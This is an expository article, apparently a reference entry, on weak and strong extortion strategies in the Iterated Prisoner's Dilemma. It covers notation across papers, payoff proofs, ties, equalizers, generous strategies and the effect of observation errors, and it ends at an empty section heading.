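Papers on this subject use different letters for the baseline and the factor, and sometimes the same letter for different things. The table shows how each paper would write a baseline of 2 and a factor of 3 with the usual payoffs. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) study how these strategies fare in evolving populations.

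| Source | Baseline | Factor | Baseline 2, factor 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao and colleagues | l, or Δ = l − P | χ | l = 2 or Δ = 1, χ = 3 |
| Roemheld | Δ | χ | Δ = 2, χ = 3 |
| Chen and Fu | O | χ | O = 2, χ = 3 |
| *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* | κ | χ | κ = 2, χ = 3 |
| Stewart and Plotkin | κ | χ, meaning the slope | κ = 2, χ = 1/3 |
| Hilbe and colleagues, 2013 | l | slope s | l = 2, s = 1/3 |
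| Hilbe and colleagues, 2012 | −γ/(α + β) | −β/α | α = φ, β = −3φ, γ = 4φ |

Roemheld uses Δ for the baseline itself, which the paper calls the offset, while Hao and colleagues use it for the baseline's distance from P. With the usual payoffs, Δ = 1 therefore means the lowest possible baseline in Roemheld's paper and the midpoint of the range in Hao and colleagues' paper.

Stewart and Plotkin's χ is the reciprocal of Press and Dyson's extortion factor, so it is at most 1, and a smaller value means that X's payoff changes more for each point of change in Y's. They also use Y, rather than X, for the player who controls the payoffs. In their game P is 0, so their extortion strategies have κ = 0, the mutual-defection payoff.

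The slope has the advantage over the factor of staying finite for an equalizer, which has a slope of 0 and an infinite factor. The slope can also be negative. Always-defect enforces the line from (1, 1) to (5, 0), which has l = 1 and slope −1/4, and always-cooperate enforces the line from (3, 3) to (0, 5), which has l = 3 and slope −2/3. The Axelrod library, a Python collection of strategies for tournaments, uses the slope for this whole family. It allows any baseline from P to R and any slope from a negative lower limit, which depends on l, up to 1.

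Replacing the factor χ with the slope 1/χ also changes the scale φ. The Axelrod library lists Press and Dyson's example with a slope of 1/3, a baseline of 1 and φ = 3/26, whereas their own φ is 1/26. The strategy is the same, because the library's formulas multiply X's payoff by 1/χ and Y's by 1, while the formulas with χ multiply them by 1 and χ. The library's φ is therefore χ times larger. Putting 3/26 into the formulas with χ would give p2 = −1/2, which is not a probability.

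The terminology also varies between papers. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), like the 2013 paper by Hilbe and colleagues, calls generous strategies "compliers". In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, "strong" describes the slope, which was 2/3 (a factor of 1.5) in the mild treatments and 1/3 (a factor of 3) in the strong ones. Both of the experiment's extortionate strategies had l = P, so even the mild one is strong extortion in Hao and colleagues' sense.

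## Weak extortion: gaining more than the opponent from every improvement

X uses weak extortion when it forces the relation s_X − l = χ(s_Y − l) with a factor χ above 1 and a baseline l at or above P. Strong extortion is the case l = P, so every strong extortioner is also a weak one. Hao, Rong and Zhou defined weak extortion this way in the 2014 preprint of *Extortion under Uncertainty*. They needed the wider category because players who sometimes misread each other's moves can't force a relation with l = P.

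Hao and colleagues renamed weak extortion "contingent" and strong extortion "dominant" in the version published in *Physical Review E* in May 2015. They chose "contingent" because Y's play decides whether X finishes ahead, even though X's gains always exceed Y's. The journal text still uses "weak" once, next to "dominant". The name "dominant" can mislead, because in game theory a dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative whatever the opponent does, and dominant extortion doesn't. For example, with χ = 3, X earns only 1 against tit-for-tat when l = 1, but 3 when l = 3.

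Just before the definitions in both versions, Hao and colleagues mistakenly write that X can't keep the four probabilities between 0 and 1 if l ≤ P, and then they define strong extortion by l = P. In a game without errors, only l below P is impossible, since l = P merely sets p4 to zero. Their sentence is correct for games with errors.

### Gains

Suppose Y changes strategy while X keeps to the same one. Writing the forced relation for each of Y's strategies and subtracting removes the baseline:

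change in s_X = χ × change in s_Y

With l = 2 and χ = 3, Y's switch from always defecting to always cooperating raises Y's payoff by 0.84 per round and X's by 2.52. Hao and colleagues describe X's increase as exceeding Y's by a fixed percentage χ, but χ is a multiple, so X's increase is 200% larger than Y's when χ = 3.

Since l drops out, this guarantee doesn't determine which player has the higher payoff. If Y switches from always defecting to tit-for-tat, Y's payoff rises by 0.38 and X's by 1.15. X gains three times as much, but both end up with 2 because X started lower.

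### Why Y does best by always cooperating

The two payoffs rise and fall together, so Y can't raise its own without raising X's. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, conclude from this that the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate unconditionally. The alignment shows only that whatever is best for Y is also best for X, but a plot of the possible payoff pairs shows that Y does best by always cooperating.

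In the quadrilateral of possible payoffs, with s_X again on the horizontal axis and corners (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1), X's line passes through (l, l), on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (3, 3). Follow the line upwards from there:

1. Y now earns more than l, so X is ahead and the line runs below the diagonal. The part of the quadrilateral below the diagonal is a triangle with corners (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 0).
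2. The line must leave this triangle through one of the two edges that meet at (5, 0). On the edge from (1, 1) to (5, 0), Y earns at most 1. On this stretch of X's line Y earns more than l, which is at least 1, so the line can't leave there. It leaves through the edge from (3, 3) to (5, 0).
3. That edge contains the averages of CC and DC rounds, the only two outcomes possible when Y always cooperates. Always cooperating therefore puts the players on this edge as well as on X's line. The edge slopes down and the line slopes up, so they meet at a single point, the one where the line leaves the quadrilateral.

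No payoffs further up the line are possible, so when Y always cooperates, both players get their highest payoffs against this strategy of X. For l = 2 and χ = 3, the line s_X = 3s_Y − 4 meets the edge s_X = 5 − (2/3)s_Y at s_Y = 27/11, which agrees with the payoff in the previous section.

The proof works for any prisoner's dilemma. If 2P is larger than T + S, the point (P, P) lies inside the figure and the lower edge runs from (S, T) to (T, S). The two payoffs add up to T + S on that edge but to more than 2P on this stretch of X's line, so the line can't leave the figure there either.

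If l is below R, the exit point lies strictly between the corners (R, R) and (T, S). A cooperating Y then earns more than l but less than R, and X earns more than R. Y has to cooperate in practically every round to reach this point, even after X has exploited it. With l = 2, an X that plays (12/13, 15/26, 9/26, 1/13) defects with probability 1/13 after mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat retaliates each time and earns 2, while a player who never retaliates earns 2.45. If l equals R, the exit point is the corner (R, R). X then never defects after mutual cooperation, so tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift do as well against X as always cooperating.

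### A shortcut that proves too much

Hao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument. In any round, X earns T or R if Y cooperates and P or S if Y defects, and T and R are both larger than P and S. They infer that X's long-run payoff is highest when Y always cooperates, whatever strategy X uses. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) repeats the argument and calls the result obvious.

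The inference treats X's moves as fixed, but in a repeated game X's later moves depend on what Y did earlier. Akin describes a pair of strategies that is a counterexample. X plays grim trigger, which defects forever after the first defection, and both players open with cooperation. If Y always cooperates, each earns 3 per round. Suppose Y instead defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates after every other outcome. Y then defects in round two, and from round three on X always defects and Y always cooperates. Y earns nothing in those rounds, while X earns 5 per round, more than against a Y who never defects.

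Grim trigger doesn't confine payoffs to a line, so a single defection by Y can move the players to a very different pair of payoffs. The conclusion holds for weak extortion because a weak extortioner's line rules out such jumps.

### Losses

X's payoff also falls χ times as fast as Y's. With l = 2 and χ = 3 as before, suppose that Y stops cooperating in every round and starts to defect at random in one round out of ten. Y's average payoff falls by 0.06 and X's by 0.17. With a larger factor, Y therefore loses less for the same harm to X. Strong extortion has the same weakness, although X never earns less than Y.

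With the usual payoffs, the lower end of X's line lies on the edge from (1, 1) to (0, 5), where Y always defects. If l is above P, X earns less than P at that end and Y earns more than P. Press and Dyson compare extortion to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. Extortion with l = P is quite similar, since both players get P if Y always defects. With l = 2, however, a Y who always defects ends up 0.62 above P and X ends up 0.15 below it, so the threat behind a weak extortioner's offer hurts X more than Y.

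### Factors close to 1

The definition leaves out tit-for-tat, which has χ = 1. Press and Dyson allow χ ≥ 1 in their formulas and treat tit-for-tat as the fair special case.

The definition sets no minimum factor above 1, so a factor of 1.01 qualifies, although it gives X a lead of only 0.02 over a constant cooperator when l = 1.

### Equalizers

The equalizer is the other extreme, the limit of very large χ, and it holds s_Y at l. Hilbe and colleagues point out that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already derived equalizers in 1997, although Press and Dyson knew of no earlier work on zero-determinant strategies.

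X can choose p1 close to 1 and p4 close to 0, and the other two probabilities follow. With the usual payoffs, Press and Dyson's formulas become

- p2 = 2p1 − p4 − 1
- p3 = (1 − p1 + 3p4)/2

Setting p1 = 2/3 and p4 = 1/3 also works, and it gives Ueda's example from the previous section, (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), which fixes Y's payoff at 2. Y can't gain by defecting because X's later moves take back exactly what a defection earns:

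- If X cooperates, Y gets 5 by defecting instead of 3, but X's chance of cooperating in the next round falls from 2/3 to 0.
- If X defects, Y gets 1 by defecting instead of 0, but X's chance of cooperating in the next round falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

Either way, Y gains 3 points for each unit of probability it gives up, since 2 divided by 2/3 and 1 divided by 1/3 are both 3. X's cooperation in a round is also worth exactly 3 points to Y, because a cooperating Y earns 3 if X cooperates and 0 if X defects, and X's chance of cooperating in the next round is 2/3 in both cases. The gain and the loss therefore cancel, and Y does equally well whatever it chooses.

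The promise of weak extortion is then empty, because X would gain more than Y from any improvement in Y's payoff, but Y's payoff cannot improve. Always cooperating and always defecting are both still best replies. With l = 2, X's own payoff can be anywhere from 0.75 to 3.67, and Y has no reason to prefer either end. Hao and colleagues list these strategies as "pinning" rather than extortion.

Any finite extortion factor leaves Y some reason to cooperate, however small. Press and Dyson note that the need to provide this reason limits X's greed.

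An equalizer can also be benign. Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both know about these strategies could agree to fix each other's payoff at R. Neither could then gain by defecting, and each could punish the other for breaking the agreement. With the usual payoffs, the strategy (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) fixes the other player's payoff at R. It does poorly if the other player doesn't reciprocate, though. Against a constant defector, X earns only 0.5, while the defector still earns 3.

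### Generous strategies

The definition allows l to equal R, although X then never finishes ahead. Stewart and Plotkin call these strategies generous, because any departure from mutual cooperation lowers X's payoff more than Y's. Hilbe and colleagues described such a player in 2012 as taking a larger share of the loss rather than of the surplus.

A generous strategy still meets the definition of weak extortion. With l = 3 and χ = 3, if Y switches from always defecting to always cooperating, Y gains 0.77 points per round and X gains 2.31. X gains three times as much as Y but only ends up with the same payoff, 3 points per round.

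*Partners or rivals?*, by Hilbe and colleagues, places generous strategies in a wider class called partner strategies. A player with a partner strategy is never the first to defect, and whenever that player earns less than R, so does the opponent. Generous strategies are the payoff-controlling partner strategies with which X never outscores Y. They give Y the same incentive to cooperate as extortion does, but are meant to produce an equal split.

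Hao and colleagues describe the distance l − P as generosity, and then discuss generous strategies as if they were a separate class. The overlap causes no problem in their own analysis, because errors make both l = R and l = P unattainable. It becomes a problem when someone applies the definition to a game without errors.

### Is "extortion" the right word?

Press and Dyson used "extortion" more narrowly, to mean taking an unfair share of payoffs above P. Akin explains the name in the same way, since whenever Y earns more than P, the players divide the excess in a fixed, unequal ratio. P is a natural reference point because it is Y's maximin payoff. Payoffs above P come from cooperation, and an extortioner with l = P takes most of this excess.

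Most later work uses this sense. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) obtains the extortioner by setting the baseline to P, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* does the same for the extortionate opponents in its tests. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* calls this case "strict" extortion. Hao, Rong and Zhou had themselves used the narrow sense, with Pan, in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (2014). In that game several players contribute to a common pool, and an extortioner's surplus over the free-rider's payoff is χ times the sum of all the opponents' surpluses.

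The broad sense has precedents too. Roemheld had already used the term "extortion" for any baseline with χ above 1. Hilbe and colleagues set the baseline at P in their formal definition in 2012, but their abstract describes extortioners as players whose gains exceed the other player's by a fixed percentage, which fits weak extortion exactly.

The choice of word matters most for baselines between P and R, where X may finish ahead of or behind Y. The next table uses the usual payoffs and χ = 3. Its second column shows X's share of the players' combined surplus over P when Y always cooperates.

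| l | X's share of the surplus over P | X's lead if Y always cooperates | Y's lead if Y always defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 1.82 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 68% | 1.36 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 2.5 | 56% | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 1.54 |

If the baseline is below R and the factor is above 1, a Y who plays the best reply gives X more than half of the gains from cooperation, because X earns more than R and Y earns less. "Extortion" is therefore a fair description when Y cares only about points. It is less fair when Y is willing to lose points to hurt X or to win. When the baseline is above about 2.08, X's largest possible deficit is bigger than its largest possible lead.

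Requiring the baseline l to be below R would improve the definition by excluding the generous strategies. But a baseline of 2.9 would still count as weak extortion, even though X could then lead by at most 0.09 and might trail by 1.46. These figures change smoothly across the range of baselines, with no natural cutoff, so anyone who reports that a player uses weak extortion should give the baseline along with the factor.

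## Strong extortion: never scoring less than the opponent

When X sets the baseline l at P, the mutual-defection payoff, X's lead over Y is (χ − 1)(s_Y − P), so X falls behind only if Y earns less than P. This can happen in some prisoner's dilemmas, and X often ties. Hao and colleagues, who define strong extortion by this baseline, are therefore wrong to write that X's payoff is always higher than Y's.

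With a strong extortion strategy, X forces a relation with χ above 1 and never averages less than Y, whatever Y does. In a game without errors, X has this guarantee if and only if l = P and T + S ≥ 2P. The usual payoffs meet the second condition, since T + S is 5 and 2P is 2.

### Why the baseline must be P

Suppose X picks a baseline above P. Then p4, which equals φ(χ − 1)(l − P), is positive, and X sometimes cooperates after mutual defection. A Y who always defects exploits X every time. In the long run Y's lead per round is

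(T − S)(χ − 1)(l − P) / [χ(T − P) + (P − S)]

The scale φ has cancelled, so X can't shrink the loss by switching less often. With the usual payoffs and χ = 3, Y leads by 0.77 when l = 2, by 0.08 when l = 1.1 and by 0.008 when l = 1.01. The loss shrinks smoothly to zero as l approaches P, but X is guaranteed to score at least as much as Y only when l = P.

If the baseline l is greater than P, X can score less than the opponent even with a longer memory. Against an opponent who always defects, X earns at most P, which is less than l. On the line X enforces, X scores less than the opponent whenever X earns less than l.

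### Why P is low enough in most games

In any single round the two payoffs add up to 2R, T + S or 2P. If T + S ≥ 2P, none of these sums is smaller than 2P, so s_X + s_Y is at least 2P in the long run too. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe and colleagues use this fact about combined payoffs to describe when two players end up in mutual defection. Here it finishes the argument in two steps. The forced relation with l = P gives

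s_X + s_Y − 2P = (χ + 1)(s_Y − P)

The left side can't be negative, so Y earns at least P. X's lead, (χ − 1)(s_Y − P), therefore can't be negative either.

X also earns at least P, because s_X − P is χ times s_Y − P. A strong extortioner therefore secures the maximin payoff, just as a constant defector does. A weak extortioner with a higher baseline doesn't. The strategy with l = 2 and χ = 3 earned only 0.85 against a constant defector. Hao and colleagues call strong extortion "secure" in the journal version, but they are referring to X's lead over Y, not X's own payoff.

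The proof still needs an opponent who beats X when T + S is below 2P. Win-stay lose-shift turns out to be one.

### Ties

Many papers slightly overstate extortion by saying that the extortioner always scores more than the opponent, when it is only guaranteed not to score less. *Extortion under Uncertainty* describes X's payoff as "always higher" than Y's. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a study of strategies that learning programs develop, says that extortioners earn more than the opponent "by a fixed ratio". The fixed ratio also applies to surpluses over P, not to payoffs. With χ = 3, X earned 3.73 against a constant cooperator's 1.91, which is about twice as much. *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (2022) uses the safer wording that the extortioner's payoff is greater than or equal to the opponent's.

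Stewart and Plotkin state that either the extortioner scores more than the opponent or both players get the mutual-defection payoff P. A tie means that the lead (χ − 1)(s_Y − P) is zero, which requires s_Y = P and hence s_X = P.

Three kinds of opponent hold X to this tie:

- **Constant defectors.** X soon stops cooperating and never starts again, since p4 is 0.
- **Tit-for-tat players.** As at any other baseline, both players earn l, which is P here.
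- **Other strong extortioners.** Two players with the same baseline both earn it, whatever their factors.

In 2012, Hilbe and colleagues made this last observation and gave it as a reason to doubt that extortion could spread within a single population.

These cases have the same cause. If Y also uses a strategy that never scores less than its opponent, then neither player can be ahead, and a strong extortioner who isn't ahead earns P. So X earns only the maximin payoff against any such opponent, however willing that opponent is to cooperate. Tit-for-tat, for example, would cooperate with a generous X, and both would earn 3 per round.

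When the extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) plays tit-for-tat and both open with cooperation, the first mutual defection comes about nine rounds later on average, and neither player ever cooperates again. Two copies of the extortioner that open with cooperation reach this deadlock in about seven rounds on average.

After mutual defection, X is never the first to cooperate. X therefore finishes ahead only if Y cooperates after mutual defection, as win-stay lose-shift does, or never defects in the first place.

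### What makes it "the most stringent case"

Hao and colleagues call strong extortion the most stringent case of weak extortion. A weak extortioner can choose the baseline l as well as χ and φ, while a strong one can choose only χ and φ, because l must equal P, the lowest value in its range. A baseline picked at random between P and R would equal P with probability zero.

Strong extortion requires X's probability of cooperating after mutual defection to be exactly zero. A single deliberate cooperation after mutual defection in the record of a game is therefore enough to rule it out.

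Confirming it is much harder. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, work out what the other three probabilities must satisfy. With the usual payoffs,

p1 = [2(p2 + p3) + 1] / 3

Their example is Extort-2, (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), which has χ = 2. They let it play 20 rounds against a player who alternates between cooperation and defection, then estimated the four probabilities from its moves as 2/2, 1/5, 3/8 and 0/4. Given the second and third estimates, the formula would need p1 to be 0.72, but the observed frequency was 1. An exact test would thus have rejected a real extortioner.

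Knight and colleagues therefore measure how far the observed probabilities are from the nearest ones that fit the formula. This also lets them test strategies with longer memories, which can behave like extortioners against some opponents and not others. The measure has to be paired with an estimate of χ, because a constant defector's observed play is also close to the extortionate strategies, with an average error of only 0.06, but its estimated χ is negative.

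### When lone cooperation costs too much

The condition T + S ≥ 2P means that if one player switches from mutual defection to cooperation, the other player gains at least as much as the cooperator loses. The gain is T − P and the loss is P − S, which are 4 and 1 with the usual payoffs. When the condition fails, lone cooperation gives the pair a lower combined payoff than mutual defection.

Roemheld pointed out in 2013 that extortion at l = P is open to retaliation in such games, where the point (P, P) lies inside the region of possible payoffs. X's line continues below (P, P), so both players can earn less than P. When they do, X falls short of P by χ times as much as Y does, and so scores less than Y.

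Roemheld's example has R = 10, S = 0, T = 11 and P = 9. X plays (0.91, 0.71, 0.92, 0), which forces the relation with l = 9 and χ = 10, and Y tosses a fair coin each round. X averages 6.46 and Y 8.75. After exploiting Y, X returns to cooperation with probability 0.92, so it cooperates in about 71% of rounds against an opponent who ignores its moves.

A coin-tosser doesn't beat extortioners in every game of this kind. In the harsher game that Chen and Fu studied, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, it only ties with them. Chen and Fu found that win-stay lose-shift beats extortioners whenever T + S is below 2P.

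Take their payoffs with χ = 2 and φ = 1/8. The formulas give

- p1 = 1 − (1/8)(1) = 7/8
- p2 = 1 − (1/8)(2 × 2 + 3) = 1/8
- p3 = (1/8)(2 + 2 × 3) = 1
- p4 = 0

X therefore plays (7/8, 1/8, 1, 0). Y cooperates after any round in which the two players made the same move, and defects after any other. Start from mutual defection:

1. Y switches to cooperation. X never cooperates after mutual defection, so X exploits Y.
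2. Y has just earned −3 and switches to defection. X always cooperates after exploiting Y, so Y exploits X.
3. Y has just earned 2 and keeps defecting. With probability 1/8, X cooperates again and Y exploits X once more. With probability 7/8, X defects, and the players are back at mutual defection.

Mutual cooperation never comes back, because Y cooperates only after mutual defection or mutual cooperation, and X always defects after mutual defection. In each cycle X exploits Y once, while Y exploits X 8/7 times on average. The outcomes CD, DC and DD occur in the proportions 8 : 7 : 7, which gives

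- s_X = [8 × (−3) + 7 × 2 + 7 × 0] / 22 = −5/11, about −0.45
- s_Y = [8 × 2 + 7 × (−3) + 7 × 0] / 22 = −5/22, about −0.23

The forced relation holds, since −5/11 is twice −5/22. X has enforced exactly the relation it chose, and loses because of it.

X aims for a surplus twice as large as Y's. When X exploits Y, X gains 2 points and Y loses 3, which puts X 2 + 6 = 8 points above the target. When Y exploits X, X loses 3 points and Y gains 2, which puts X 3 + 4 = 7 points below it. To stay on target, X therefore has to let Y exploit it eight times for every seven times it exploits Y.

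With the usual payoffs, the same calculation favours X. For χ = 2, X ends up 6 points above the target when it exploits Y and 9 points below when Y exploits it, so Y exploits X only twice for every three times X exploits Y. Against win-stay lose-shift, Extort-2 earns 2.25 and its opponent earns 1.63.

In general, Y exploits X p3/(1 − p2) times for each time X exploits Y. At l = P this ratio is

[(T − P) + χ(P − S)] / [χ(T − P) + (P − S)]

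It is above 1 exactly when P − S > T − P, or equivalently T + S < 2P. This condition doesn't depend on φ, or on χ as long as χ is above 1. So in these games win-stay lose-shift beats every extortioner with l = P, and a constant defector beats every extortioner with a higher baseline.

In the harsher game, X earns −5χ/(7χ + 8) against win-stay lose-shift and Y earns −5/(7χ + 8), so X does worse by being greedier. Raising χ from 2 to 10 lowers X's payoff from −0.45 to −0.64 and raises Y's from −0.23 to −0.06.

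Other opponents do better or worse against the strategy (7/8, 1/8, 1, 0):

| Y's behaviour | s_X | s_Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| Alternates between cooperation and defection | −0.54 | −0.27 |

A player Y who simply alternates, without looking at X's moves, beats X by more than win-stay lose-shift does. But in each of these wins Y scores less than it would by always defecting, which earns 0, or always cooperating, which earns 0.56. A Y who cares only about points therefore still does best to give in. The failure of the guarantee matters if Y is willing to accept a lower score to finish ahead, or if Y happens to play win-stay lose-shift for other reasons.

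Chen and Fu say that an extortioner is unbeatable only if T + S is greater than 2P, but an extortioner also never scores less than its opponent when the two are equal. In that case, the players can tie without settling into mutual defection. For example, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −2, win-stay lose-shift and an extortioner cycle through CD, DC and DD equally often, so each earns (−2 + 4 + 1)/3 = 1, which is P.

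Some of the best-known results on extortion come from the donation game, which Stewart and Plotkin used and the 2012 paper by Hilbe and colleagues focuses on. In this game, a cooperator gives up c to give the other player a larger benefit b, so T + S = b − c, which is positive, and P = 0. T + S is therefore always greater than 2P, so these results don't show how extortion fares when T + S is below 2P.

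### Unbeatable strategies that don't extort

Never scoring less than the opponent is not an unusual property. Always-defect has it, since a player who never cooperates is never exploited. Tit-for-tat has it too. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe and colleagues call every strategy with this property competitive, and they find all the memory-one strategies that qualify. For a game that goes on forever, their conditions reduce to

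- p4 = 0
- p2 + p3 ≤ 1

(If p2 is 1, X also has to open with defection. Otherwise a constant defector could exploit X in every round.)

The proof needs only the balance between X's switches. With p4 = 0, the identity from the averaging argument becomes

p3 v3 = (1 − p1) v1 + (1 − p2) v2

Since p3 is at most 1 − p2, the share of DC rounds, v3, is at least the share of CD rounds, v2. X's lead is (v3 − v2)(T − S), so X never scores less than the opponent.

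Hilbe and colleagues use two opponents to show that both conditions are needed. A constant defector beats any X with p4 above 0. A player who cooperates only after mutual defection beats any X with p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 above 1, by the same cycle as in the worked example. Testing a memory-one strategy against these two opponents is therefore enough to tell whether it is competitive.

No payoffs appear in the two conditions, so competitive strategies exist in every prisoner's dilemma. The payoff condition comes in with the forced relation. For a strategy with l = P,

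p2 + p3 = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(T + S − 2P)

For an extortioner, p2 + p3 is at most 1 exactly when T + S ≥ 2P. The sum is 9/8 for X in the harsher game and 1.63 in Roemheld's example. Tit-for-tat has χ = 1, so its sum is 1 in every game, and it is unbeatable even in games where no extortioner is.

The two conditions leave the first probability, p1, free, while the formula for extortion fixes it once X has chosen p2 and p3. Most competitive strategies therefore force no linear relation between the players' payoffs. For example, Y's long-run payoff against grim trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0), can't exceed X's, but the pairs of payoffs don't fall on a line.

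Strong extortion differs from other strategies in how it treats an opponent who cooperates. The next table compares four competitive strategies that force a linear relation. All four give both players 1 if Y always defects.

| X's strategy | s_X, s_Y if Y always cooperates | What Y gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always-defect, (0, 0, 0, 0) | 5, 0 | −1 |
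| Equalizer at P, (1/2, 0, 1/4, 0) | 4.33, 1 | 0 |
| Strong extortion with χ = 3, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | 3.73, 1.91 | 0.91 |
| Tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 3, 3 | 2 |

If X always defects, Y scores less by cooperating, and if X plays an equalizer strategy, Y's score doesn't depend on whether Y cooperates. Tit-for-tat fully rewards Y for cooperating, but X gets no larger a share of the gain than Y. Of these strategies, only extortion rewards Y for cooperating while X keeps most of the gain.

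Hilbe and colleagues call a strategy requiting if X can earn more than P only when Y does as well, provided that X is never the first to cooperate. Always-defect and the equalizer are not requiting, because X can earn 5 or 4.33 while Y earns no more than 1. In games with T + S above 2P, the extortion strategies are exactly the zero-determinant strategies that are both competitive and requiting. Hilbe and colleagues prove this for games in which later rounds count a little less than earlier ones, where tit-for-tat doesn't force an exact relation. When all rounds count equally, tit-for-tat is also competitive and requiting, so the definition of extortion must also require χ above 1 to exclude it.

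Conditions for extortion can easily admit a strategy that never scores less than its opponent but does not reward the opponent for cooperating. Knight and colleagues give three conditions: the formula for p1, p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 < 1. The strategy (1/3, 0, 0, 0) meets all three, yet it soon defects forever. It enforces a relation with χ = −4, so Y loses one point for every four that X gains. With the usual payoffs, adding the condition 4p3 > 1 − p2 excludes such strategies.

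Never losing also says little about how often a player wins. Knight and colleagues ran a tournament among 204 strategies, in matches of 2,000 rounds. Here are the results for three of the competitive strategies that took part:

| Strategy | Share of matches won | Share of rounds in mutual defection | Points per round | Rank by points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-defect | 92.9% | 80.0% | 1.81 | 203 |
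| Extort-2 | 85.1% | 65.2% | 1.82 | 200 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 15.7% | 2.64 | 69 |

Always-defect wins any match in which the opponent cooperates even once. One cooperation may not be enough for Extort-2, because a defector can exploit it a few times before it stops cooperating. This leaves Extort-2 a few points behind in a match of limited length, but the shortfall doesn't grow with the length of the match. Its expected total shortfall is at most (T − S)/(1 − p2) = 10 points, or 0.005 per round after 2,000 rounds. In 2012, Duersch and colleagues used "unbeatable" for a strategy whose total deficit stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts.

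Later work often sorts strategies by whether a player acts as a partner or a rival. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) describe rivals as players who seek a one-sided advantage, including through extortion. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, study "friendly rivals", which never let the other player earn more but cooperate fully with copies of themselves. They note that no memory-one strategy does both. This must refer to play with occasional errors, because without errors tit-for-tat does both if the copies open with cooperation.

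Longer memory makes friendly rivals possible, but it can't turn a strong extortioner into one. If two players both enforce the relation with l = P and χ > 1, each earns P, however much they remember. A friendly rival therefore cannot enforce this relation if it is to earn more than P against another friendly rival.

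## Errors and short games: which kind of extortion remains possible

A strong extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. If X sometimes misreads Y's move or makes a move it didn't intend, it will sometimes cooperate after mutual defection, and a constant defector then scores more than X. The chance that a game stops after any round doesn't cause this problem, so strong extortion remains possible in fairly short games but not in games with errors.

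### Misread moves

In the model that Hao and colleagues use, neither player sees the other's move. Each gets a signal of it that is wrong with probability η. For example, Y may say that it was too busy to help, and X can't be sure whether this is true. A player's payoff in a round depends only on that player's own move and signal. A cooperator gets R after a signal of cooperation and S after a signal of defection, whatever the other player really did. If payoffs depended on the real moves, the players could work out those moves from their payoffs.

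Averaging over the signals gives an expected payoff for each pair of real moves:

- T_E = (1 − η)T + ηP
- R_E = (1 − η)R + ηS
- P_E = (1 − η)P + ηT
- S_E = (1 − η)S + ηR

With the usual payoffs and η = 0.05, the expected payoffs are 4.8, 2.85, 1.2 and 0.15. Mutual defection now gives each player an expected payoff above 1, because a defector who wrongly sees cooperation gets 5. The long-run payoffs s_X and s_Y are averages of these expected payoffs. The two players' errors may be correlated, but only η affects what X can force.

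X's four probabilities now refer to what X sees. For example, p2 is the probability that X cooperates after cooperating and seeing a defection. After real mutual cooperation, X sees cooperation with probability 1 − η and defection with probability η, so it cooperates again with probability (1 − η)p1 + ηp2. X's switches between cooperation and defection must still balance in a long game, so the averaging argument works as before, with these blended probabilities and the expected payoffs. To force s_X − l = χ(s_Y − l), X needs

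- CC: (1 − η)p1 + ηp2 = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R_E − l)
- CD: ηp1 + (1 − η)p2 = 1 − φ[χ(T_E − l) + (l − S_E)]
- DC: (1 − η)p3 + ηp4 = φ[(T_E − l) + χ(l − S_E)]
- DD: ηp3 + (1 − η)p4 = φ(χ − 1)(l − P_E)

### Why strong extortion disappears

Strong extortion would need l = P_E, since a constant defector beats X at any higher baseline. This makes the right side of the DD equation zero. Neither term on the left can be negative, and both η and 1 − η are positive, so p3 and p4 must both be zero. The left side of the DC equation is then zero too, but its right side, φ[(T_E − P_E) + χ(P_E − S_E)], is positive. The two equations therefore contradict each other for any η above 0.

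X must sometimes cooperate after exploiting Y, or Y would have no reason to cooperate, but X must never cooperate after mutual defection. These requirements contradict each other because X can tell the two situations apart only by Y's move, which it sometimes misreads.

Hao and colleagues attribute the result to the uncertainty that errors add to the payoffs. But uncertainty alone isn't enough to explain it, because X's moves are already random in a game without errors, and strong extortion works there.

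In *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, Mamiya and Ichinose (2019) proved that only two kinds of memory-one strategy force a linear relation between payoffs when players misread moves: those that satisfy the four equations, and those that cooperate with the same probability after every outcome. The second kind always forces a downward-sloping line, so X gains when Y loses. Neither kind can be a strong extortioner in this model, so no memory-one strategy can.

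Errors also rule out exactly generous strategies. If l = R_E, the CC equation requires p1 = p2 = 1, which contradicts the CD equation. Hao and colleagues had left open whether generous strategies exist in games with errors. With errors, weak extortion is therefore possible only for baselines strictly between the two ends of its range.

### Slips in X's own moves

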